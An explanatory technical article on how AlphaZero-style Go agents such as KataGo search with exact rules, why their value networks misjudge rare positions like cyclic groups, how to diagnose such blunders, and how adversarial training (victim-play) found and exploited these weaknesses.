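# Value-network failures in game agents that search with exact rules

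## How does an AlphaZero-style agent choose a move?

AlphaZero is a program that plays board games at a superhuman level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced the program, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within a day, starting from random play and given only the rules. Many later programs copy its design, including KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download and run. An agent of this kind has two parts, an exact simulator and a neural network. The simulator is code that applies the true rules of the game to compute the position after any sequence of moves. The network has two outputs, or heads. The value head estimates who will win from a given position. The policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, which is a first guess at how likely the move is to be the right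 choice. Researchers usually call the two heads the value network and the policy network, though they share most of their weights.

Since the simulator is exact, the agent never mispredicts what a move does to the board. It can still blunder, because no computer can search Go or chess to the end, so the agent relies on a value network to estimate the result from the positions where its search stops. The difference between this estimate and the true result under best play is the value error. Some value errors are very large. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a trained opponent that beats KataGo in over 97% of games at superhuman search settings, even though human amateurs can beat that opponent.

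### One pass of the search

Before each move the agent runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried, and it grows the tree one position at a time. Each pass through the tree (papers also call it a simulation or a playout) follows the same routine, which Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write out in pseudocode:

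1. Select a path. From the root, the agent scores every legal move with a formula, takes the move with the highest score, and does the same at each position it arrives at until it steps outside the tree.
2. Apply the rules. The simulator computes each position along the way, including the new one at the end, and checks whether the game is over there.
3. Evaluate the new position. If the game is over, the rules supply the result. Otherwise the network takes the position as input and returns one value and one set of priors.
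4. Back the value up. The agent retraces the path to the root, adds one visit to every move on it, and folds the new value into each move's running average. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips at every move.

AlphaZero made 800 such passes for each move of its training games. After the passes, in a match, it plays the root move with the most visits. In training games, it picks a root move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, which keeps the games varied.

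Visits are a sensible basis for the choice because the formula sends most passes to moves whose averages hold up. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives an example. The network's priors may favour a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the average for the pawn move drops, and later passes go to a safer alternative. The gain from all this can be very large. Braun's own small chess network reached a rating of 1,658 Elo when it played straight from its priors, and 3,251 Elo with 100,000 passes per move. (On the Elo scale a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.)

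AlphaZero's MCTS values a move by averaging all the network values below it in the tree. Older chess engines instead use minimax, which assumes the best reply at every level and passes only that reply's value upward. Silver and colleagues argued that a network's errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root. However, errors can cancel only if the network overestimates some positions and underestimates others.

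### The selection formula

The formula in the first step goes by the name PUCT. For a position s and a legal move a, it computes

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(sum of N) / (1 + N(s,a))

and the agent follows the move with the highest score. The symbols mean the following:

- Q(s,a) is the average of the values that earlier passes through move a have backed up, from the viewpoint of the player to move at s.
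- P(s,a) is the policy network's prior for the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits the move has had so far.
- The sum of N is the total number of visits to all the legal moves at s.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. KataGo's original version used 1.1 and Braun's chess program uses 1.5.

The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase.

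In this invented example, a position has three legal moves and the search has made 100 passes. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. c is 1.1, and the square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 70 | 1.1 × 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.093 | 0.393 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 25 | 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 26 = 0.127 | 0.327 |
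| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.1 × 0.10 × 10 / 6 = 0.183 | 0.433 |

Move A has the best average and by far the best prior, but the next pass goes through C because C has only five visits. Suppose that this pass ends in a position that the value network rates at −0.35 for the player choosing here. C's average falls from 0.25 to (5 × 0.25 − 0.35) / 6 = 0.15, its visits rise to 6, and its score drops to about 0.31. The following pass goes through A. If the agent had to move before that pass, it would play A, which has the most visits (70 of 101).

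A move without visits has no average, so programs assign it a starting value, and they do this differently. Frankston and Howard use zero. KataGo takes the average of the parent position and subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried. With a parent average of 0.30 and tried moves that hold 0.81 of the prior, an untried move starts at 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.12. Because it starts below the parent's average, it needs a reasonable prior to get its first visit.

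Under this formula, search never completely stops trying a move. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that have equal priors, one paying out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The worse machine keeps receiving plays, but its share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total, so a hundred times as many plays cuts the share by a factor of ten. Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that if all moves have the same value, visits spread out roughly in proportion to the priors. Search therefore moves away from the policy network's first guess only where the backed-up values differ between moves, and those values all come from the value network except at finished games.

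### How self-play trains the two heads

Training starts from a network with random weights. The agent plays games against itself, with the same network and the same search on both sides. For each position it stores two things: the share of visits that each legal move received, written π, and the final result of the game, written z (−1, 0 or +1 for the player to move). It then adjusts the network to reduce

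loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where v is the value head's output and p(a) is the prior that the policy head gives to move a. The first term pulls v towards the result of the game. The second is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares, so the policy head learns to copy the search. The improved network guides the next batch of games, whose searches are better in turn and supply better targets. AlphaZero's run in Go took 21 million games. KataGo uses the same scheme with a slightly different error measure for the result.

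The value head gets a weaker training signal than the policy head. The policy head receives a full distribution over moves from every searched position, while the value head, as Wu puts it, has "only one noisy binary result per entire game". Every position in a game gets the same label, regardless of which positions decided the result. Wu eased this problem in KataGo by spending less search on each game to finish more games. KataGo ran a deep search (600 positions at first, later 1,000) on about a quarter of its turns and a quick search on the rest, and recorded only the deep searches for training.

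Rare positions fare worst under this arrangement. The loss is an average over training samples, and KataGo drew its samples uniformly from a moving window of recent games, so a kind of position counts in proportion to how often self-play produces it. KataGo's main run of 2019 generated about 241 million samples from 4.2 million games. A kind of position that made up one in a million of those samples would have supplied about 240 over the whole run, and fewer independent results, because neighbouring positions in a game share their label. At its largest, the window held about 22 million samples, so it would have contained perhaps 22 examples at a time. An error on so few samples hardly changes the total loss, so gradient descent devotes little of the network's capacity to correcting it.

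The labels may also be wrong. The result z records the outcome of a game between two copies of one network. If both copies mistake a doomed group of stones for a safe one, neither attacks it, the game can end with the group still standing, and the label then confirms the mistake. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes self-play as a likely source of KataGo's most famous blind spot for a related reason: playing a single opponent with the same strength and habits may discourage exploration.

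Programs can widen the range of positions they see in training. KataGo, following AlphaZero, mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that unlikely moves get tried. Braun started about half of the training games from archived positions with interesting untried alternatives, and more often sampled the positions where search had changed the priors most. These measures add variety around ordinary play, but some kinds of legal position still seldom or never turn up. Such positions are off-distribution, and the value network still evaluates them, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of games.

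### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next turn. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points.

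An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. An opponent's stone there would have no liberties, so the opponent can play there only if the move captures something. A group with one eye can still fall, because the opponent fills the liberties outside first and the eye last. Two separate eyes make a group safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once. Here X has two eyes in the top left corner of the board, and O can never capture the group, although O surrounds it completely:

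```
. X . X O
X X X X O
O O O O O
```

A group of stones is alive if its owner can save it against best play and dead otherwise, even while its stones are still on the board. Human players agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them. But in Wang and colleagues' matches, KataGo played under computer Go rules that score the board automatically.

A ko is a shape in which the two players could capture one stone back and forth forever. The basic ko rule forbids immediate recapture, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Most rule sets add a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

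A cyclic group is a connected group that closes into a large ring around other stones. In this example X has one:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . O O O O O . .
. O X X X X X O .
. O X a O O X O .
. O X O . O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O O O O . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The ring has sixteen stones. O's stones outside the ring and the seven inside it have taken all its liberties except the point a. If O plays at a, O captures the whole ring. X can't save it, because an X stone at a would fill the ring's last liberty without capturing anything. The rings in real games are bigger and more irregular, but the rules treat them like any other group, and an amateur can count their liberties in the usual way. KataGo's value network has nevertheless given the owner of such a ring a winning chance above 99% until shortly before the capture.

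### What KataGo adds

David Wu built KataGo to reduce the computation needed for self-play training. His 2019 run surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about one fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's search and training loop broadly follow AlphaZero's, and much of the saving comes from training the network on more informative targets.

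Besides the result of the game, KataGo's network predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end, what the final score will be, and how the opponent will reply to the current move. The ownership target helps because the result provides only one label per game. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership target produces a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere. In Wu's tests, a run without the ownership and score targets needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, and a run without the opponent's reply needed 1.3 times as much. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra predictions only speed up training and are not used to choose moves.

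KataGo's network also receives more information than AlphaZero's. In Go, AlphaZero's network receives the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to move. KataGo's receives the recent moves, the rules in force and some features that Wu programmed by hand. These features mark stones with one, two or three liberties, moves that the ko rules forbid, and areas that would stay safe even if their owner passed forever. They also mark ladders, sequences in which one atari after another drives a group to its capture. A ladder can run across the whole board, which makes it hard to recognise from local patterns, but ordinary code can resolve it with a short calculation. Without these features and two small shortcuts for the end of the game, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training. None of the features in the 2019 design marks a group that closes into a ring.

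The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Distant parts of the board influence each other through many successive layers, or through layers Wu added that take averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

### How many visits make KataGo superhuman?

Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With one visit, the agent doesn't search and plays directly from the policy network. KataGo gets stronger with more visits, gaining Elo roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits.

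The usual threshold for superhuman play comes from an estimate by Wang and colleagues for the strongest KataGo network of 2022. No one had tested that network in a long series against top professionals, so they estimated its strength through a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. From this, Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and they rated its improved final version at 4,395 Elo or more, when the top human was rated 3,845. The strongest network of the original KataGo paper was about as good as that version at equal visits. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this older KataGo network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. They extrapolated that the older network would gain another 834 points by going from 1,600 to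 80,000 visits. Subtracting both gaps puts the 2022 network without search at about 2,738 Elo, the level of a weak professional. This is consistent with its rank on a public Go server, which is around that of a top-100 European player.

From there the estimate rises with the number of visits. It is about 3,063 at 8 visits, superhuman beyond 128, and about 4,500 at 512, which is over 600 points above the best human. Tseng and colleagues tested a KataGo network from the end of 2023 and put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

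The exact figures are uncertain. A record of 20 wins in 20 games is statistically compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83%, and each comparison in the chain assumes that ratings are transitive, so that a player who beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones. That assumption is reasonable among ordinary players, and at several hundred visits the margin is large enough to allow for considerable error. But these ratings describe results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beats a KataGo rated far above every human, even though it loses to amateurs.

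## What does an exact simulator rule out as the cause of a mistake?

An agent that chooses moves by looking ahead can go wrong in five places. It can mispredict what a move does (its dynamics) or what a finished game is worth (its reward). It can misjudge an unfinished position (its value) or put too little weight on the right move (its policy). It can also combine this information badly (its search). DeepMind's program MuZero, which builds on AlphaZero, learns the first four. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes it as running learned policy, value, transition and reward models inside Monte Carlo tree search. When MuZero blunders, the fault could therefore lie in any of the five, whereas KataGo's exact simulator rules out errors in dynamics and reward.

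### What the exact rules remove

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three places where AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to compute the next position, to discard illegal moves, and to recognise a finished game. KataGo's search uses them in the same way. The inference then runs as follows:

1. Every position in the search tree is the one that would really arise from the moves leading to it, so the dynamics are correct.
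2. Every finished game in the tree carries its true result. Go awards nothing before the end of the game, so there is no other reward to get wrong.
3. If the agent still picks a losing move, then it either gave some unfinished position a wrong value, or it never reached, or gave too little weight to, the positions that would have changed its choice.

MuZero has none of these guarantees beyond the current position. It converts the board into a hidden state (a large array of numbers), and a learned function computes a new hidden state for each move it considers. Nothing blocks illegal moves inside the search tree, and the search can continue past the end of the game.

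An agent that searches with exact rules can still fail to foresee their consequences. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's simulator enforces superko in every line it searches, but the attack still won 91% of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 at 512 visits. The simulator can reject the recapture only when the search reaches that position, so until then the agent depends on the value network to account for the problem.

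### The causes that remain

Six possible causes are left, and several can contribute to the same blunder.

- The value head misjudges the positions where search stops, which in the middle of a game of Go are often a hundred or more moves from the end.
- The policy head gives the refutation a tiny prior, and search hardly visits it. The two heads share most of their layers, so a position that misleads one may well mislead the other.
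- The search budget runs out too early. Settings other than the number of visits matter here too. Wang and colleagues note that at a fixed number of visits, KataGo tends to play worse when it spreads the search over more parallel threads. If the program draws its move at random in proportion to visits, it will also sometimes play a move that its own search ranked second.
- The backup averages. Suppose that 900 passes have rated a move at +0.8 before search finds the reply that refutes it. After 100 more passes through that reply, each worth −1, the move still averages (900 × 0.8 − 100) / 1000 = 0.62. With unlimited visits the average would converge to the true value, but the agent has to move long before then.
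- The hand-built input features are incomplete or wrong. Wu's liberty marks stop at three, so a group with four gets none and the network has to work out the number itself. A bug in the code that detects ladders would also feed the network false information, even though the simulator was correct.
- The program scores the game by a different rule from the one people have in mind. The agent may then be playing correctly by its own rules when a spectator sees a blunder, or the reverse.

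According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs without an input feature for ladders struggle to judge them, even with thousands of search passes per move. But a programmer can only write a feature for a weakness that someone has already noticed.

Hand-written code can also cause a blunder by itself. To counter an adversary that won by getting KataGo to pass too early, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. This created a new weakness in seki, a standoff that both players should leave alone because whoever plays first loses stones. In one such position, the unmodified KataGo at 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the extra rule, it has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5 points. An adversary trained against the modified program learned to set up similar positions repeatedly, though it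 lost to the unmodified one.

When KataGo lost by passing early in Wang and colleagues' matches, it had misjudged the position under the rules it was given. The matches were scored automatically under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count most stones left on the board for their owner, dead or not. Some people suspected that KataGo passed early because it expected dead stones to be removed first, as they are in games between humans. But Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and KataGo had trained under this version of the rules at least as often as under any other. So the mismatch was between the rules and the spectators' expectations.

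### Exact rules are not an exact opponent

The simulator computes the position after any reply, but it does not determine which reply the opponent will choose. At the opponent's turns, search applies the usual selection formula from the opponent's side, with priors from the agent's own policy head and values from its value head. This is reasonable during self-play, because the opponent is a copy of the agent. In a match, this method implicitly assumes that the opponent misjudges the same positions as the agent. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the opponent in the search seldom tries to capture it.

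A wrong model of the opponent does damage when the real opponent finds a good move that the model leaves out. If the search had correctly found the opponent's best replies, a real opponent who played differently could only do worse. In KataGo, such an omission comes from an error in the value or policy head on positions where the opponent is to move, so it is not a seventh cause on the list.

An agent can also miss a win because it models its opponent as too weak. Wang and colleagues' adversary searches with exact rules, but at the victim's turns it takes moves straight from the victim's policy network. This models KataGo well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, the adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had held a winning position and lost it through a mistake. When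 Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate the victim's search as well, it found a correct move in all five positions, although the number of simulated visits it needed ranged from 10 to 100,000. The rules and the adversary's network stayed the same, so the five mistakes came from the opponent model.

### Checks that separate the causes

The checks below start from a position where the agent chose a losing move and someone already knows the refutation. None requires retraining the network. Two of the causes are easy to test directly, and the rest take more work. One of the easy tests is to count the final board under both scoring rules, and the other is to compare the hand-built inputs with the actual board.

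The raw network output can be checked by evaluating the position without search, both before the mistake and after the refutation. If the value is badly wrong after the refutation has been played, the value head is at fault, at least in that position. If the value is right but the refutation had a tiny prior, the policy head is the more likely cause. AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, can display the priors, the raw value after each top move and the value after search. If the last two differ, search changed the estimate for that move, for better or worse. If the raw value was right and the searched value is wrong, the error came from positions further down the tree.

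KataGo's ownership output can narrow down the cause further by showing which group the network has misjudged. KataGo can also average its root priors over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, so the priors from one orientation may not match those the search used. It's worth checking all eight orientations before attributing the mistake to the policy head.

Researchers can look for the trigger of a wrong value by changing one stone, without changing the winner or the best move, and running the network again. If the value jumps, the edit has located a feature that affects the network's evaluation but not the result. If the value stays equally wrong, the trigger is probably elsewhere on the board. Wang and colleagues used this method on cyclic groups, where breaking the ring drastically changed the evaluation.

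Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) automated a similar test in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They looked for ways to make the agent make a mistake by adding one or two "meaningless" stones where they could not affect the outcome. With two stones, their attack succeeded over 90% of the time against networks alone and over 58% of the time against agents that ran 50 passes of search. This suggests that a short search corrects some of these errors but leaves many in place.

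Edited boards have the drawback of lacking a genuine move history. KataGo's network receives the last five moves as well as the stones, and the documentation for KataGo's *Analysis Engine* recommends entering a game's real moves where possible, partly so that the program handles ko correctly. Wang and colleagues criticised the added-stone tests because the move history made it look as if KataGo itself had just chosen a strange move. A fair comparison would enter both the original and the edited position as bare stones and avoid positions with an active ko.

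One test is to play the refuting move by hand and search from the resulting position, so that the move's low prior no longer matters. If the agent's estimate drops to a loss within a few hundred visits, the agent could evaluate the line but had not explored it enough, and the fault lies in the policy head or the search budget. If the estimate stays high, either the value head is still wrong in the positions that follow or the policy head gives a later move of the refutation too low a prior. Repeating the test after each further move shows where the estimate drops, and therefore roughly how far ahead the original search needed to look.

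If the agent switches to a correct move when given more visits, its original search budget was too small. The value head may still be at fault, since a better estimate might have made the extra search unnecessary. If the choice stays wrong, the distribution of the new visits helps identify the cause. If most go through the refutation and the average is slowly falling, averaging is delaying the correction. If the refutation still gets almost none, the policy head is the likely cause. If it gets plenty and the values below it remain high, the likely cause is the value head.

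It is much better to test the effect of more search in a fixed position than over whole games. An adversary usually wins less often when its victim searches more, but Wang and colleagues give three reasons why this may overstate the benefit of search. With more search, the adversary's model of the victim becomes less accurate, the victim differs more from the one the adversary trained against, and the victim might simply form fewer rings without judging them any better. They therefore had an expert pick the last position in each lost game where the victim could still have won, and reran the victim's search there with up to 500,000 visits. Some of the moves it chose were neither right nor wrong because they only postponed the decision, so counting every move other than the original blunder as a success would have overstated the benefit of search.

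### What these agents cannot show

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so none of its failures can come from errors in its dynamics. Its failures therefore don't show that learned values are more fragile than learned dynamics. A KataGo with learned dynamics might have had the same blind spots and others as well.

MuZero provides some indirect evidence. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, search with MuZero's learned model improved as much with extra thinking time as AlphaZero's search with the exact rules. This was true up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. In Atari video games, MuZero stopped improving at around 100 passes and then got slightly worse, which they tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. But these experiments measured ordinary playing strength. KataGo's blind spots hardly affect its ordinary strength,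 so the Go result doesn't show how learned dynamics would perform against an opponent looking for errors.

The checks above would also be harder to run on MuZero. Its training adjusts the dynamics, reward, value and policy together, and its hidden states don't have to correspond to actual boards. A wrong value three moves into the tree might therefore come from the value head or from the function that produced the hidden state. A partial test would be to play the same three moves on a real board, have MuZero encode the resulting position, and compare its value with the one in the tree. If only the value in the tree was wrong, the learned dynamics would be the likely cause.

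## How are positions that fool these agents found?

The checks in the previous section require a known blunder, and ordinary play rarely reveals a suitable one. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its misjudgement of cyclic groups before they did. They found it by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Other researchers have used a similar method against AlphaZero or edited positions from real games until the agent misjudged them.

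### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. It is AlphaZero's training loop, except that the agent plays against a fixed opponent instead of a copy of itself:

1. Give the adversary a small network with random weights. Theirs had 6 blocks of layers, against 40 in the strongest victim, and one evaluation cost about a fiftieth as much.
2. Play games between the adversary and the victim, whose weights never change.
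3. Store only the positions where it is the adversary's turn, and train both heads on them in the usual way. Training on the victim's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate the victim.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a harder one and continue.

During a game the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attacker may run KataGo's network on any position but may not read its weights, so the adversary starts with random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also expected the random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might have just become a stronger Go player.

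However, a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and if it loses every game, the results don't show which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets help because the adversary can still learn from a lost game which player ended up owning each point. The rest of the solution is the curriculum in step 4. The curriculum for the adversary that attacks cyclic groups had 28 stages. In the first 11, the adversary played successively later KataGo networks without search, starting with an early one as small as its own. The other 17 kept the strongest network and raised its search budget from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next stage when it won more than 50% of its games, and in later stages more than 75%.

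The first adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early, needed only about 92,000 games. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, that adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then ran the same method on the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found the weakness in cyclic groups.

### Adversarial MCTS

The adversary also searches before each move. In its search tree, it takes the victim's moves from the victim's network instead of its own, and it selects its own moves with the usual formula. The averages in the tree leave out the adversary's evaluations of unfinished positions where the victim is to move, which its network never trained on.

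Suppose, for example, that a move by the adversary threatens a large group and the victim has only one reply that saves it. The adversary's network gives a value of −0.8 after that reply and +0.9 after any other. An ordinary search that finds the saving reply sends most of its passes there, so the average for the adversary's move falls towards −0.8. But suppose the victim's policy network gives the saving reply a prior of only 2%. If the search draws replies from the victim's priors, the average is about 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.87, so the move is excellent against this victim even though it is bad against good play.

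Wang and colleagues tested three variants, which differ in how closely they model the victim:

| Variant | How the tree chooses the victim's reply | Victim network evaluations per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (A-MCTS-S) | Draws it from the victim's priors | 1 |
| Sampling with symmetries (A-MCTS-S++) | Averages the priors over rotated and mirrored boards, then draws | Up to 8 |
| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | Runs the victim's own search | About as many as the victim's visits per move |

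Only the recursive variant accounts for the victim's search. If it copies the victim's settings, it predicts the victim's moves accurately, apart from the randomness in that search. It also takes a lot of compute. An adversary with 600 visits per move that fully simulated a victim with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million victim visits for a single move.

How much the extra accuracy helps depends on the adversary. The passing adversary had trained only against victims without search, and with the sampling variant it won 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits. With the recursive variant it won 88%, but its win rate fell to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits. An early version of the cyclic adversary also did better with the recursive variant, winning every game in that test. The final version did so well with the sampling variant that the recursive variant brought no improvement at up to 128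 victim visits, the highest number tested.

The adversary can beat a KataGo that searches thousands of positions, even with such a crude model of its opponent, probably because the model affects only the adversary's lookahead. The adversary's value network trained on the results of real games, many against victims with large search budgets, so it could learn which traps still work against a victim that searches.

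A compromise is to simulate the victim with a small part of its real search budget. Against a victim with a million visits, simulating 100 visits per reply adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim uses. Wang and colleagues recommend this for future attacks on agents that search heavily.

### What the attack cost

The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train. A GPU-day here is one day of work by a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used about 14% of the victim's training compute. The passing adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the victim's compute.

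Most of the compute used to train the cyclic adversary went into the victim's search. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the victim's 57 million, but the games at the end of the curriculum took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much. The last part of the training brought little improvement. After 1,206 GPU-days (7.6% of the victim's compute), the adversary already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the remaining thousand GPU-days raised this to 95.7%.

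These amounts of computation matter because a high win rate alone would prove little. Anyone with enough computing power could train KataGo for longer and use the new version to beat the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that took much less computation to train than its victim and that weaker players could still beat.

### Winning without playing well

The cyclic adversary meets the second condition easily. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go novice, played one game against it with each colour and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on the public Go server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It therefore beats KataGo even though it loses to amateurs, all of whom KataGo beats when they play normally.

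When the adversary played humans, its search still simulated KataGo, which weakens this comparison. A better model of the human players might have helped the adversary, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, since their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. The final cyclic adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one.

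In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary's moves were poor from the start, and KataGo estimated its own winning chances at above 90% before move 10. The adversary then either captures a huge group or loses nearly everything. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten of the adversary's games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It did best against that victim with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more lookahead didn't help.

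Strange moves alone are not enough to beat KataGo when it searches. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves, filled the edge of the board, followed a spiral, or mirrored KataGo's last move. The best of these won 45% of its games as white against the unpatched KataGo without search, but none worked well once KataGo had 4 visits. The cyclic adversary must therefore have learned something more specific than how to play strange moves.

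A small network can also judge these positions accurately. Near the end of the passing adversary's games against KataGo without search, the adversary's own value head estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. In the same games, KataGo's value head put KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99.5%.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs at strengths they considered superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits per move and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

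A person did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help:

1. Place a group of stones and lure the program into surrounding it, so that the program's own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program notices the danger and defends.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout the game for the capture to decide the result. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS, where it was the strongest program available. He also beat it when it started with 9 extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack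 against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

The trained adversary probably did so much worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because its moves depend on exactly how KataGo replies. A person can adapt the plan when the opponent answers differently, so Pelrine's wins are better evidence that the programs share the weakness. Fifteen games are too few for a precise win rate. JBXKata005 is a version of KataGo, so the evidence about other programs comes mainly from the wins against Leela Zero and the other people's results.

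### An approximate best response

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a similar method at DeepMind around the same time. Once one player's behaviour is fixed, a two-player game becomes a problem for a single learner, with the other player as part of the environment. The best possible solution is called a best response. They approximate it by training an AlphaZero-style agent that queries the opponent's policy at the opponent's turns in the search tree. The method also handles games with hidden information, such as poker, by calculating from the opponent's policy how likely each hidden hand is and sampling from those probabilities before each pass through the tree.

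Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested the method in games where they could compute an exact best response. In seven small games with hidden information, they trained it against opponents that were close to optimal but still had weaknesses. The method achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would. Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, so the same check isn't possible there.

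In Go, a trained opponent played two versions of AlphaZero, each with 800 search passes per move. One version learned its values from final results, as in the original design. The other learned them partly from its own estimates later in the game, and it won about 77% of the games between the two. The trained opponent won about 40% of its games against this stronger version but only about 20% against the original. A program can therefore become stronger against ordinary opponents while becoming easier for a trained one to beat, although two training runs are weak evidence for ranking the two training methods.

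Those figures come from training directly against the full search. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% using a curriculum that raised the victim's search in stages from 1 pass to 800, but Wang and colleagues read the plotted results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 passes. They also estimate that this AlphaZero's strength is between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. Wang and colleagues' own result is therefore stronger evidence that a superhuman agent can have such a weakness.

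### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Both teams relate their results to exploitability, which measures how much an agent loses to a best response compared with perfect play. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the definition that Timbers and colleagues use becomes

exploitability = ½ · (result of the best response as first player + result of the best response as second player)

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because its opponent loses with one colour whatever it gains with the other. An agent that always loses to a best response, whichever colour it plays, has the maximum exploitability of 1.

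A trained adversary can do no better than the best response, so its average result is a lower bound on exploitability. That average is 2p − 1 if the adversary wins a share p of its games and plays each colour equally often. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. If it played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least about 0.95, apart from sampling error. A win rate of 20% would give a bound of −0.6, which is uninformative because exploitability is never below 0.

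A failed attack does not show that an agent is safe. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing adversary, but lost all 1,048 games it played without search against the cyclic adversary. The weaknesses an attack finds can also depend on where the adversary's training starts. For example, the adversary that learned to exploit seki started from the weights of an early KataGo network.

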